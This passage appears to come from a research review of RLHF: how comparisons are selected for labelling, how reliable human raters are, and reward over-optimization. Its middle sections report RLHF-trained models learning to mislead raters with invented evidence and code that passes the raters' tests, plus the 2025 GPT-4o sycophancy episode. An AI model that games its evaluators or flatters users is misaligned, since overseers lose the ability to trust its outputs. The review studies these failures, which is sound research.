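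Suppose, for example, that the original model copies a sentence in 5% of its summaries and the trained model does so in 90%. Only 1.4% of queries with four summaries from the original model would contain two or more summaries with copied sentences, so the reward model would learn almost nothing about which sentences are worth copying. With four summaries from the trained model, 99.6% of queries would. Collecting new comparisons during training means that people label the kind of text the policy now writes, much as drawing clips from recent recordings kept labels current for simulated robots.

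The queries are still a random sample of that text, though, including any whose answers the reward model already predicts. Collecting fresh data also has a drawback, because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied. A selection rule might address this, and Bai's team partly made up for it by showing raters several versions of the assistant at once.

They did use a reward model to choose some responses. For about 54,000 comparisons, the program generated multiple candidates for each response, usually 16, and showed the rater the one with the highest score. Stiennon's team included summaries chosen the same way, in some cases from 512 candidates. This method selects for predicted quality and ignores uncertainty. A response can score highest because the reward model was trained on hundreds like it, and then a label adds little. A label is much more useful when the response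 scores highest because the reward model is wrong about it.

Bai and colleagues wanted high-scoring responses because they had found their reward models less reliable on them. Later comparisons were harder to predict. Their final reward model matched the raters' choices on 74% of comparisons between the starting model's responses, 70% of those between responses selected by score, and 67% of those between responses from the weekly updated assistants. Some of this difficulty may be epistemic, but some may be aleatoric, because good responses can be hard for anyone to rank.

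### Four working years of reading

In 2017, choosing queries well could save a few dollars, but comparing text takes much more labor. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries take over four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes per comparison and a 40-hour week, which is about 8,300 hours. At that rate, comparing summaries takes very roughly 80 times as long as comparing video clips did. The estimate is consistent with the "thousands of labeler hours" that Stiennon and colleagues report for a dataset about two thirds as large.

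Stiennon's team found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. A selection rule that made each label twice as useful would save around 4,000 of the 8,300 hours. If the developer used all 8,300 hours anyway, the rule would instead raise accuracy by about one point, which a small experiment could easily miss.

The four papers say surprisingly little about selection, given these costs. Only Ziegler and colleagues discuss it, writing that once developers collect labels in batches, any existing method for choosing batches would apply, and they list several. They planned to adopt batches to make quality control easier. Stiennon's team adopted them the following year, but without a selection rule. None of the papers reports trying a selection rule and finding that it failed. Bai and colleagues come closest to giving a reason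 for not selecting examples carefully. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. In 2022 Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier work on fine-tuning language models that had actively chosen which examples to send to people.

Later developers of open models planned their prompts more carefully, but mostly by subject. For Tulu 3, released in late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI gathered prompts from public datasets and had language models write more, to cover skills such as mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. It also removed prompts that overlapped with its tests. To make preference data, it collected responses from a pool of models, had GPT-4o score them in place of human raters, and paired the best response with a randomly chosen worse one. For much of the preference data in Olmo 3, released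 a year later, the institute paired a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. When a computer could check the answers, it did select by difficulty, leaving out problems that the model already solved most of the time. Measuring difficulty this way takes computing time but no human labels.

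## Since 2021: How well people judge generated text

Agreement rates show how often raters make the same choice, but not whether that choice is right. Since 2021, researchers have checked raters' judgments against firmer standards, such as who wrote a text, whether its claims are true, and whether a program works. Raters often did poorly, and in one experiment they did worse after the model had learned to win their approval.

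### Telling machine text from human text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read five stories, local news articles or recipes and rated them on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The machine texts came from GPT-2 or GPT-3. Raters correctly told human from machine text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. In both cases, they chose a "definitely" rating about half the time.

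The researchers read 150 of the explanations that raters gave in the GPT-3 test. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned meaning. Some raters took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. One rater, reading a story by GPT-3, was sure that no machine would understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

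Another 1,170 people received one of three short trainings before judging passages. Written advice raised accuracy to 52%, comparing human and machine passages side by side raised it to 53%, and practising on three passages, with the answers explained, raised it to 55%. Only the gain from practice was statistically significant, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Practice doubled the share of reasons that concerned meaning, but it also raised the share of "definitely" verdicts to about 65%, so confidence grew more than accuracy.

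Someone who can't tell which of two recipes a machine wrote may still know which is better, so these results don't mean that raters' comparisons are random. They do show that hurried raters look at grammar and style. By 2021 language models rarely made mistakes in either, and their remaining errors were mostly in the content, which takes longer to check.

### What a single score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much different errors affect a rater's overall opinion. One group of raters checked 900 texts, mostly written by four language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted the scores as a weighted sum of the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered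 it much less.

Raters also had trouble judging one quality at a time. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that the same model had written to a different prompt, which made it irrelevant but no less true. Raters marked more factual errors in these responses, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick impression of the whole response and let it affect every rating.

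In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in different tones. They also checked a sample of the responses themselves to estimate how many actually contained factual errors.

| Tone requested | Factual errors marked by raters | Factual errors marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
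| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked errors about half as often as the researchers did when the tone was cautious, and less than a tenth as often when it was authoritative. The researchers checked only 300 responses across five styles, so the differences between styles in their own error rates could be chance, but the gap between their rates and the raters' is too large for that.

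Assertive responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. It is unclear whether tone raised the scores, since good responses may simply sound more assured. If it did, a model trained on such scores can improve them by sounding more certain. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of the effect, because the models also differed in other ways.

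In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove that averaging 1-to-5 ratings can reverse even a careful rater's real preference. Suppose a rater judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. System X always writes stories worth 3.0, which get a 3. Half of system Y's stories are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. X's stories are better on average (3.0 versus 2.6), but Y's get the higher average rating (3.5 versus 3).

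Comparisons avoid the rounding, but a system can win most of them and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails badly. Comparisons can also contradict each other. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) points out that human comparisons in machine translation contests often failed to produce a consistent order. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A.

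Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed asking raters about whole systems. In their test, 90 raters read stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, in response to five prompts each. They rated every story and estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another. The researchers expected each GPT-3 model to beat the next smaller one, and people to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The estimates produced all five expected results, while the ratings produced two.

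This result is less clear than it looks from the count. A tie was expected because Clark and colleagues found that people couldn't tell the two kinds of author apart, but that doesn't mean people like both equally. The preference for people over the smallest model was significant only at the 10% level. The method also evaluates a system as a whole, so it can't supply the labels on individual responses that a reward model needs.

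### Mistakes, tastes and vague questions

Raters can disagree because some of them lack the time or knowledge to see that a response is wrong. They can also disagree because they understand both responses but want different things, or because the prompt is so vague that each rater interprets it differently. More time and expertise should reduce mistakes, and clearer prompts should reduce misunderstandings, but neither will remove differences in taste.

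Researchers increasingly treat these causes separately. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when raters have to draw on their own beliefs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation. It also warns that the causes interact, because different groups may read an ambiguous text differently.

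Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how common each cause is. They used two collections of comparisons, MultiPref, with four raters per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as divisive if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more of ten causes to each. Six of the ten were:

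| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Applying that share to the divisive pairs gives about 29% of all pairs in MultiPref and 18% in HelpSteer2. These are generous estimates of how much disagreement is more than noise, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and a pair may contain one long and one short response without length being the reason that raters split. The researchers also agreed with each other only moderately about the causes.

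A stricter count includes only pairs where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. These made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Indifference is unlikely to explain these cases, although an error that only some raters noticed could still produce them. Based on these figures, between a quarter and three quarters of the divisive pairs reflect more than noise. Asking the same raters again some weeks later would narrow this range by showing how often people change their answers.

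The usual training methods hide these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined HelpSteer2 scores. It separated two responses by 1.57 points on average when the raters agreed, and by 1.34 points when they held strong opposite views. A policy trained with this reward model would learn to favor one side almost as strongly as if everyone agreed. More labels on such a pair would mostly confirm that opinion is divided. This uncertainty is aleatoric as long as the model has no information about who is judging. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that predict a range of scores for each response were better at recognizing divisive pairs.

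### Training on an imperfect judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is increasingly optimized against an imperfect reward model. Using human raters would have required too many labels, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. The researchers had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

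They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both formulas the gold score rises at first, peaks and then falls, a pattern called reward over-optimization. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1 at d = 2 and returns to its starting level of 0 at d = 4. Since the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, these values put the peak at about 150 responses per prompt and the return to zero at about 24 million. No developer would sample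 that many responses, but reinforcement learning can keep moving the model away from its starting point for as long as training continues.

The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score would not notice the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score eventually fell. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed error with the same variance as the gold score. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for errors that raise the score, and only half of the apparent gain is real. But the gold score would still rise with the proxy score, so the errors must have followed some other pattern.

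Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, and so did larger proxies. The penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard in RLHF, was less useful than expected. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

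Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the gold score.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

In Gao's experiment the gold reward model was correct by definition. Real raters make mistakes, and Wen and colleagues tested whether models trained with RLHF exploit those mistakes. Besides the programming task, they had 35 people judge answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The raters saw two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which was right. One reward model for this task was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences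 from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
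| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, because there were only two answers to choose from.

Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model's invented statistics persuaded a rater. After RLHF, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

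Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average compared with 540. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and tight time limits. The programming reward was an artificial rule, though it matched the raters' habits. The experiment therefore shows that a standard RLHF procedure can teach a model to mislead people, but not how often this happens in large commercial systems.

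In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

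Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the new model, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes used in training, and if people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a test too.

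An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled study because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on the effect of each.

### Helping the raters

One remedy is to hire experts. Saphra and colleagues report that in machine translation, automatic measures matched expert judgements better than ordinary crowdworkers did. In the GPT-4o case, the experienced testers were the ones who noticed something wrong. But experts also need enough time. Ten minutes was not enough for Wen's programming raters, who were experienced in Python.

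Narrower questions can also help. When Hosking's raters checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, those errors counted for more in the score. This is an inexpensive improvement, but it only directs raters' attention. They missed most factual errors even when the form included a question about them and instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Agreement was high on whether a response was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect) and lower on whether it was factually wrong (0.64). Saphra and colleagues add that scores for supposedly separate qualities tend to rise and fall together.

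Raters can give still more specific feedback by marking the passage that contains an error. A reward model then learns where the fault is, as well as that the whole response was worse. Hosking and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues that used such feedback in RLHF. It is unknown whether this would stop a model from learning to mislead. Wen and colleagues, whose raters gave only one verdict on each output, list finer feedback as something to test.

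Another option is to give raters an AI assistant that criticizes the response, writes tests for a program or argues the other side. With a good critique, raters can check one claim, such as whether a particular input crashes the program, which is easier than searching for errors. However, Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors, and they name a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues as the exception. The assistant may also mislead the rater. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, who found that people can rely too much on a language model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong.

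Saphra and colleagues prefer to replace opinions with practical tests where possible. For a translation, one can count the corrections a professional translator has to make, or ask readers questions they can answer only if the translation is accurate. Such tests measure usefulness directly, but they take more work than a quick comparison and suit some prompts better than others. For example, a request for a metaphor about time has no obvious follow-up task.

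### Judging the models of 2025 and 2026

Time still limits human evaluation of newer systems. For *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), people compared texts from twelve trained text generators and from real documents. The researchers showed them only the first 35 words of each text, to keep them attentive and the work quick. The paper acknowledges that such short excerpts can't show whether a long text is coherent.

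People's expectations of a model also affect their opinion of it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A web page described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 when it was oversold and 4.79 when it was undersold. After three tasks, the difference was smaller but still present. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description.

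Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data may measure people's expectations at least as much as the model. This goes further than their experiment, which measured impressions of a named model. People who compare two responses without knowing where they came from have no name or description to shape their expectations. Expectations are more likely to affect the ratings that users give inside a branded product.

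Trained judges with good reference material can still find faults in the strongest models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), trained judges compared open-ended responses with expert-validated answers and found deviations in every model tested. The paper argues that models that perform similarly on automatic tests can differ considerably when people examine their responses in this way.

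*EuroExec* (2026) reports a similar result for business decisions. Experts judged six frontier models on 413 complex questions. A response solved a question if it met 60% of a checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric. The best models solved about half the questions, while human experts solved more than 90%. The form of the question put to the judges mattered here too. For Claude Fable 5, human judges and a judge model nearly agreed on the checklist, at 61.9% and 61.0%, but the humans gave a lower rubric score, 4.14 compared with 4.54. The experts spent more than 4,000 hours on the evaluation, or almost ten hours per question, whereas Gleave and Irving had allowed five minutes for comparing two summaries.

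## Since 2022: Selection rules tried on text often fail to beat random sampling

Careful judgements of text take minutes or hours each, so a selection rule that made each judgement more useful could save a lot of work. Gleave and Irving tried three selection rules on comparisons of summaries, and none beat random sampling. Later experiments on text have mostly found small or inconsistent gains. The largest reported savings, from 2025, come mostly from questions with short answers that a program can check.

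### Three rules and 4,096 comparisons

Gleave and Irving used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team had collected, 92,858 of them for training, and hid the raters' choices. Their learner could reveal 4,096. Each time, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and a selection rule picked one of them. The reward model had 417 million parameters. The three rules were:

- **Least confident:** pick the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
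- **Thompson sampling:** pick one member of an ensemble at random, then the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.
- **Variance:** pick the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most, much like the 2017 rule for clips.

They trained each version five times. No rule did significantly better than random sampling with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels, whether the test summaries came from Reddit or from news articles. A modest benefit would have been hard to detect, though. Even with all 92,858 comparisons, the same model matched the raters' choices on Reddit summaries only about 62% of the time, 12 points better than guessing.

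The first rule doesn't separate uncertainty caused by a lack of data from uncertainty caused by disagreement among raters. Gleave and Irving think rater disagreement was often large enough in these comparisons to mask the effect of missing data, which would explain why the rule failed. The variance rule should avoid this problem, but it failed too. Either disagreement among the ensemble's models was a poor measure of what they had yet to learn, or the rule used a good measure badly, or the comparisons were all about equally informative.

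To find out, Gleave and Irving needed to know how wrong the ensemble was about each comparison. A single human choice can't show this, since a rater who picks A might have had a 55% or a 95% chance of doing so. They therefore trained a separate reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They used this "oracle" to label comparisons for a new ensemble, picking A 70% of the time when the oracle gave A a 70% chance. They could then measure the ensemble's real error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

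The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to this error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members, the number used in 2017. It was highest, at 0.36, with 42 members, where disagreement explained 13% of the variation in error.

Gleave and Irving conclude that the failure was largely due to poor uncertainty estimates. There may have been other causes, because even a correlation of 0.36 between estimated uncertainty and error should help a little. If both were normally distributed, the most disputed of 16 random comparisons would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 for a perfect estimate. But labeling a comparison with a large error won't necessarily improve predictions on others.

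Gleave and Irving suspect that disagreement was a poor guide because the ensemble's members stayed too similar to one another, and so tended to make the same mistakes. Every member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with only a new, random final layer. Training each member on its own resample of the data made no significant difference. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but if they are right, staying close to it makes it harder to measure what the ensemble still doesn't know. They suggested pretraining several smaller models separately, or using thousands of members, but tested neither. Some later ensembles did help to choose comparisons.

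### Choosing documents for people to summarize

In a separate line of research, the label is a whole text. The program selects a document, a person writes a summary of it, and the model learns to imitate that summary. The results apply only partly to RLHF because nobody compares two responses. But writing a good summary usually takes more work than choosing between two, so researchers have at least as much reason to select documents carefully.

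Tsvigun, Lysenko and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested this on emails, how-to articles and scientific papers, with the subject lines, headlines and abstracts as summaries. None of the rules based on uncertainty beat random sampling. The worst of them had the model write a summary of n words or word pieces and scored the document as

1 − (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(1/n),

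where each p is the probability that the model gave to one piece. A two-word summary with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of 0.4. Among the emails, this rule picked out a horoscope with the subject line "These things are beginning to scare me". No model could have worked out that subject line from the text, so learning it was no help with other emails. Almost 9% of the emails the rule selected were also redundant.

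Tsvigun and colleagues proposed a rule that ignores the model's uncertainty and looks only at how similar the documents are to each other. They call it in-domain diversity sampling. With the setting that worked best, a document's score is

0.67 × (average similarity to unlabelled documents) − 0.33 × (average similarity to labelled documents).

The following invented values show what the rule does.

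| Document | Similarity to unlabelled | Similarity to labelled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical email on a new subject | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Typical email, close to ones already labelled | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Horoscope | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

This rule beat random sampling on all three collections, with especially large gains when there were few labels. It is also convenient for the people writing the summaries, because the program can select every document before they start. Tsvigun and colleagues measured quality mainly by the words a summary shared with the stored one, which the earlier survey of evaluation methods found to be a weak measure. On emails, the rule also did better on an automatic check of whether summaries agreed with their source.

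### When uncertainty is not a sign of error

In a broader test, no selection rule consistently beat random sampling. *Active Learning for Natural Language Generation* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2023) compared random sampling with four rules, including the one from Tsvigun's team, on nine datasets covering four tasks: paraphrasing, making sentences more formal, summarizing, and writing questions. The experiments used up to 1,000 labels and five repeats. No rule had a clear benefit for paraphrasing or formality, and the results for summaries and questions were mixed.

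Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, sometimes from the first 20 examples. The model, FLAN-T5, could already follow instructions and needed only a few examples to learn what each task required, so choosing better examples couldn't improve it much.

Perlitz and colleagues also question whether uncertainty means the same thing in text generation as in classification. Suppose a model has to paraphrase "The meeting has been cancelled" and gives a 50% probability to each of "The meeting is off" and "They called off the meeting". The model has 1 bit of uncertainty, but both paraphrases are correct. A rule that selects uncertain examples would choose this sentence, and the person's answer would only teach the model to prefer one good paraphrase to another.

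Another kind of rule estimates how much each possible answer would change the model, as expected policy divergence did for robot movements. This is impractical for written answers, because a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces allows 10^40 possible answers that are ten pieces long. When a rater compares two texts, there are only two possible answers, so the estimate is much easier to make.

### Combined rules, and a large saving on trivia questions

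In *DUAL*, Giouroukis, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2025) plotted the documents that the diversity rule selected and found that it often stayed in one dense region of the collection and missed the rest. On how-to articles, one model trained on the rule's selections led at first, but began to decline after 40 or 50 documents and ended up below random sampling.

Their own method starts with the documents that the diversity rule ranks highest. The model writes several summaries of each, with random parts of its network switched off, and the method measures uncertainty by how much these summaries differ. It discards documents with extreme uncertainty, since they are probably noise, and sends the most uncertain of the rest for labelling. It then removes the whole starting group from the pool, so that the next search covers different documents. It also fills part of every batch with randomly chosen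 documents.

With 150 labels, this method matched or beat random sampling in all twelve combinations of four collections and three models. Diversity and uncertainty, when used alone, each did worse than random sampling in some of them. Some of the method's reliability probably comes from its random picks, which limit the damage from a poor choice of the other documents. The best method also depended on the model. On the how-to articles, it was uncertainty for one model, diversity for another, and the combination for the third.

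A retest from August 2026, *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* by Ioannou, Passali and colleagues, also had mixed results. The combined method did best on one collection of news articles with one model, while uncertainty alone did best on another collection with a different model. The diversity rule sometimes started far behind every other method. This happened on emails with the PEGASUS model, where Tsvigun's team had reported that the rule beat random sampling throughout. The cause may be how a program measures similarity. Tsvigun's team found that the rule did substantially worse if they skipped extra training of the model that turns documents into numbers.

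Ioannou and colleagues proposed another rule, which picks documents similar to the labelled ones that the model currently handles worst. It generally matched or beat the other rules. It was slightly slower than the diversity rule but much faster than the methods that measure uncertainty. In the most extreme case, it chose a batch in 1.6 seconds, while the method based on uncertainty alone took 1,064 seconds. However, Ioannou and colleagues noted the "surprising competitiveness" of random sampling with large label budgets.

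*ATGen* (Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger reduction in the labels needed. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. With labels for 4% of the collection, three selection rules matched the level that random sampling reached with over 12%. One rule combined uncertainty with diversity. Another, from *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization* (2024), took into account how likely the model was to invent things about each text. The third chose a set of texts that together resembled as much of the pool as possible. All three also beat random sampling on school mathematics, reading comprehension and email subject lines, and they kept their lead on the trivia and mathematics questions when a language model supplied the answers.

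Three of these four tasks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. A model that is uncertain between two answers to a trivia question may well be wrong, so the objection from Perlitz and colleagues hardly applies. Only the email subject line task could have many good answers. The savings on trivia questions are therefore encouraging for tasks with an answer key, but weak evidence about requests that people have to judge.

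### Testing the assumptions on translation

In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) asked whether the examples that selection rules look for are useful at all. They first tested six rules with three models translating English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. With 100 examples, a rule significantly beat random sampling in 7 of the 54 combinations of rule, model and language, by about two points at most on a 100-point scale. They ran each combination only three times and did not correct for the number of tests, so chance alone would produce about three such wins. The information rule from Houlsby and colleagues accounted for three of the seven.

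Next, they drew 100 random sets of 100 examples each, trained a model on each set, and measured the sets in eleven ways, such as the range of vocabulary and the model's average uncertainty. Together, the measures explained between 5% and 15% of the variation in translation quality. This is little or no better than chance, since eleven columns of random numbers would explain about 11% on average.

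However, random sets may be too similar to each other for this test to be conclusive. The average uncertainty of 100 random examples varies only a tenth as much as the uncertainty of single examples. If uncertainty is normally distributed, nearly all random sets will be within 0.2 standard deviations of the pool's average, whereas the top 100 of 10,000 examples will average about 2.7 standard deviations above it. A measure could therefore make little difference among random sets but a large difference at the extreme. The ordinary test did include such extreme sets, so its meager results are the stronger evidence.

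Flores and colleagues also split the examples into tenths by how well the model could already translate them, and trained on 500 from each tenth. Models generally did best after training on examples they could already translate fairly well. Most selection rules avoid these easy examples, and the rule from Ioannou's team picks the neighbors of hard ones. Hard examples can simply be bad translations, but the researchers read through the Filipino set and found that this was not the reason there.

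The order of the examples had a surprisingly large effect. The researchers took ten sets of 100 examples, trained on each in ten different orders, and compared the variation within each set with the variation between sets. Order accounted for 53% to 90% of the total variation. If all ten sets were equally good, this method would attribute about 91% to order, so in some cases the choice of examples made no measurable difference. In one run, the model learned the Filipino word *panalangin* (prayer) and then used it wrongly in 253 of 1,012 test sentences. It did not make this mistake after training on the same examples in another order.

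These budgets were very small, and the researchers tried only one learning rate. With 500 examples, order still accounted for 65% to 94% of the variation, but developers who train reward models often have tens of thousands of comparisons, and order might well matter less with that much data. The results do help explain why earlier papers disagree. If shuffling the same examples changes the outcome this much, an average over three or five runs can easily make a useless rule look better than random sampling or hide the benefit of a good one.

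### Experiments that hide labels and reveal them on request

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers simulated the labelling. They took a dataset that already had labels, hid them, and revealed each one when the selection rule chose that example. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) examines this practice, which is standard in active learning research.

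Comparing selection rules can take thousands of hours of human labeling. Gleave and Irving tested four ways of choosing which comparisons to label, including random sampling, and ran each five times with 4,096 labels. If every run had selected different comparisons, they would have needed about 82,000 labels. At their estimate of five minutes per comparison, that is about 6,800 hours of reading for a single experiment.

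Margatina and Aletras explain how such simulations can understate the benefit of selection. Researchers usually clean a dataset before publishing it, for example by removing texts on which people disagreed. This makes the data more uniform, so a random sample is already fairly diverse and a selection rule has little to improve on. Poor cleaning, on the other hand, leaves in garbled texts and wrong labels, which uncertainty rules tend to select. In a real project, someone could discard these examples, but a simulation trains on them with their stored labels. Margatina and Aletras cite a 2023 study by Snijders and colleagues on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Uncertainty rules did poorly in that study at first, but they beat random sampling once the researchers removed such outliers from the pool.

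Simulations can also make selection look better than it is. Researchers often choose the first few examples so that every kind of label is represented, which is possible only because they already have the labels. The pool usually dates from a single period, whereas users' requests change over time. The selected examples may also suit only the model that helped to choose them. This is a problem because datasets often stay in use after the model is replaced, and a developer who has spent the label budget can't pay to label a new set.

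Simulations also count every label as taking the same amount of time, but examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. A rule that halves the number of labels saves no labeling time if each one takes twice as long.

Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations understate the benefit more often than they overstate it. The *ATGen* results show that a simulation can still produce a large gain. Only trials in which people label fresh material could settle the matter, and these are too expensive to run.

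Free text adds a further difficulty, because a document has many acceptable summaries and the dataset usually contains only one. Comparisons are even more restrictive, because a stored choice applies only to the two responses the rater saw, not to any pair that includes a new response. Gleave and Irving could therefore select only among pairs that Stiennon's team had already chosen to label. They warn that this may understate the benefit of selection, since a program that could write new pairs of summaries might find more informative ones. In RLHF, the policy also keeps producing new kinds of responses as it improves, which a simulation with a fixed set of old pairs leaves out. The earlier projects at OpenAI and Anthropic got their best results from labelling those new responses.

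Margatina and Aletras treat active learning and RLHF as different tools, one for deciding which examples to label and the other for training a model on people's feedback. A developer can use either alone, but Margatina and Aletras suggest that active learning could make RLHF more data-efficient.

### How many practitioners use it

To learn what happens outside simulations, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed 144 people who work on language processing in universities and industry (*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, 2025). Of these, 63 (44%) had used active learning, compared with 20% in a similar survey in 2009. The two samples aren't really comparable, and the new one probably overstates how common the method is, because the researchers invited 601 people who had written papers about it.

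Among people who had tried other remedies for a shortage of labelled data but not active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 37% expected it to take too much work to set up. A quarter had never heard of it, and only 14% doubted that it worked.

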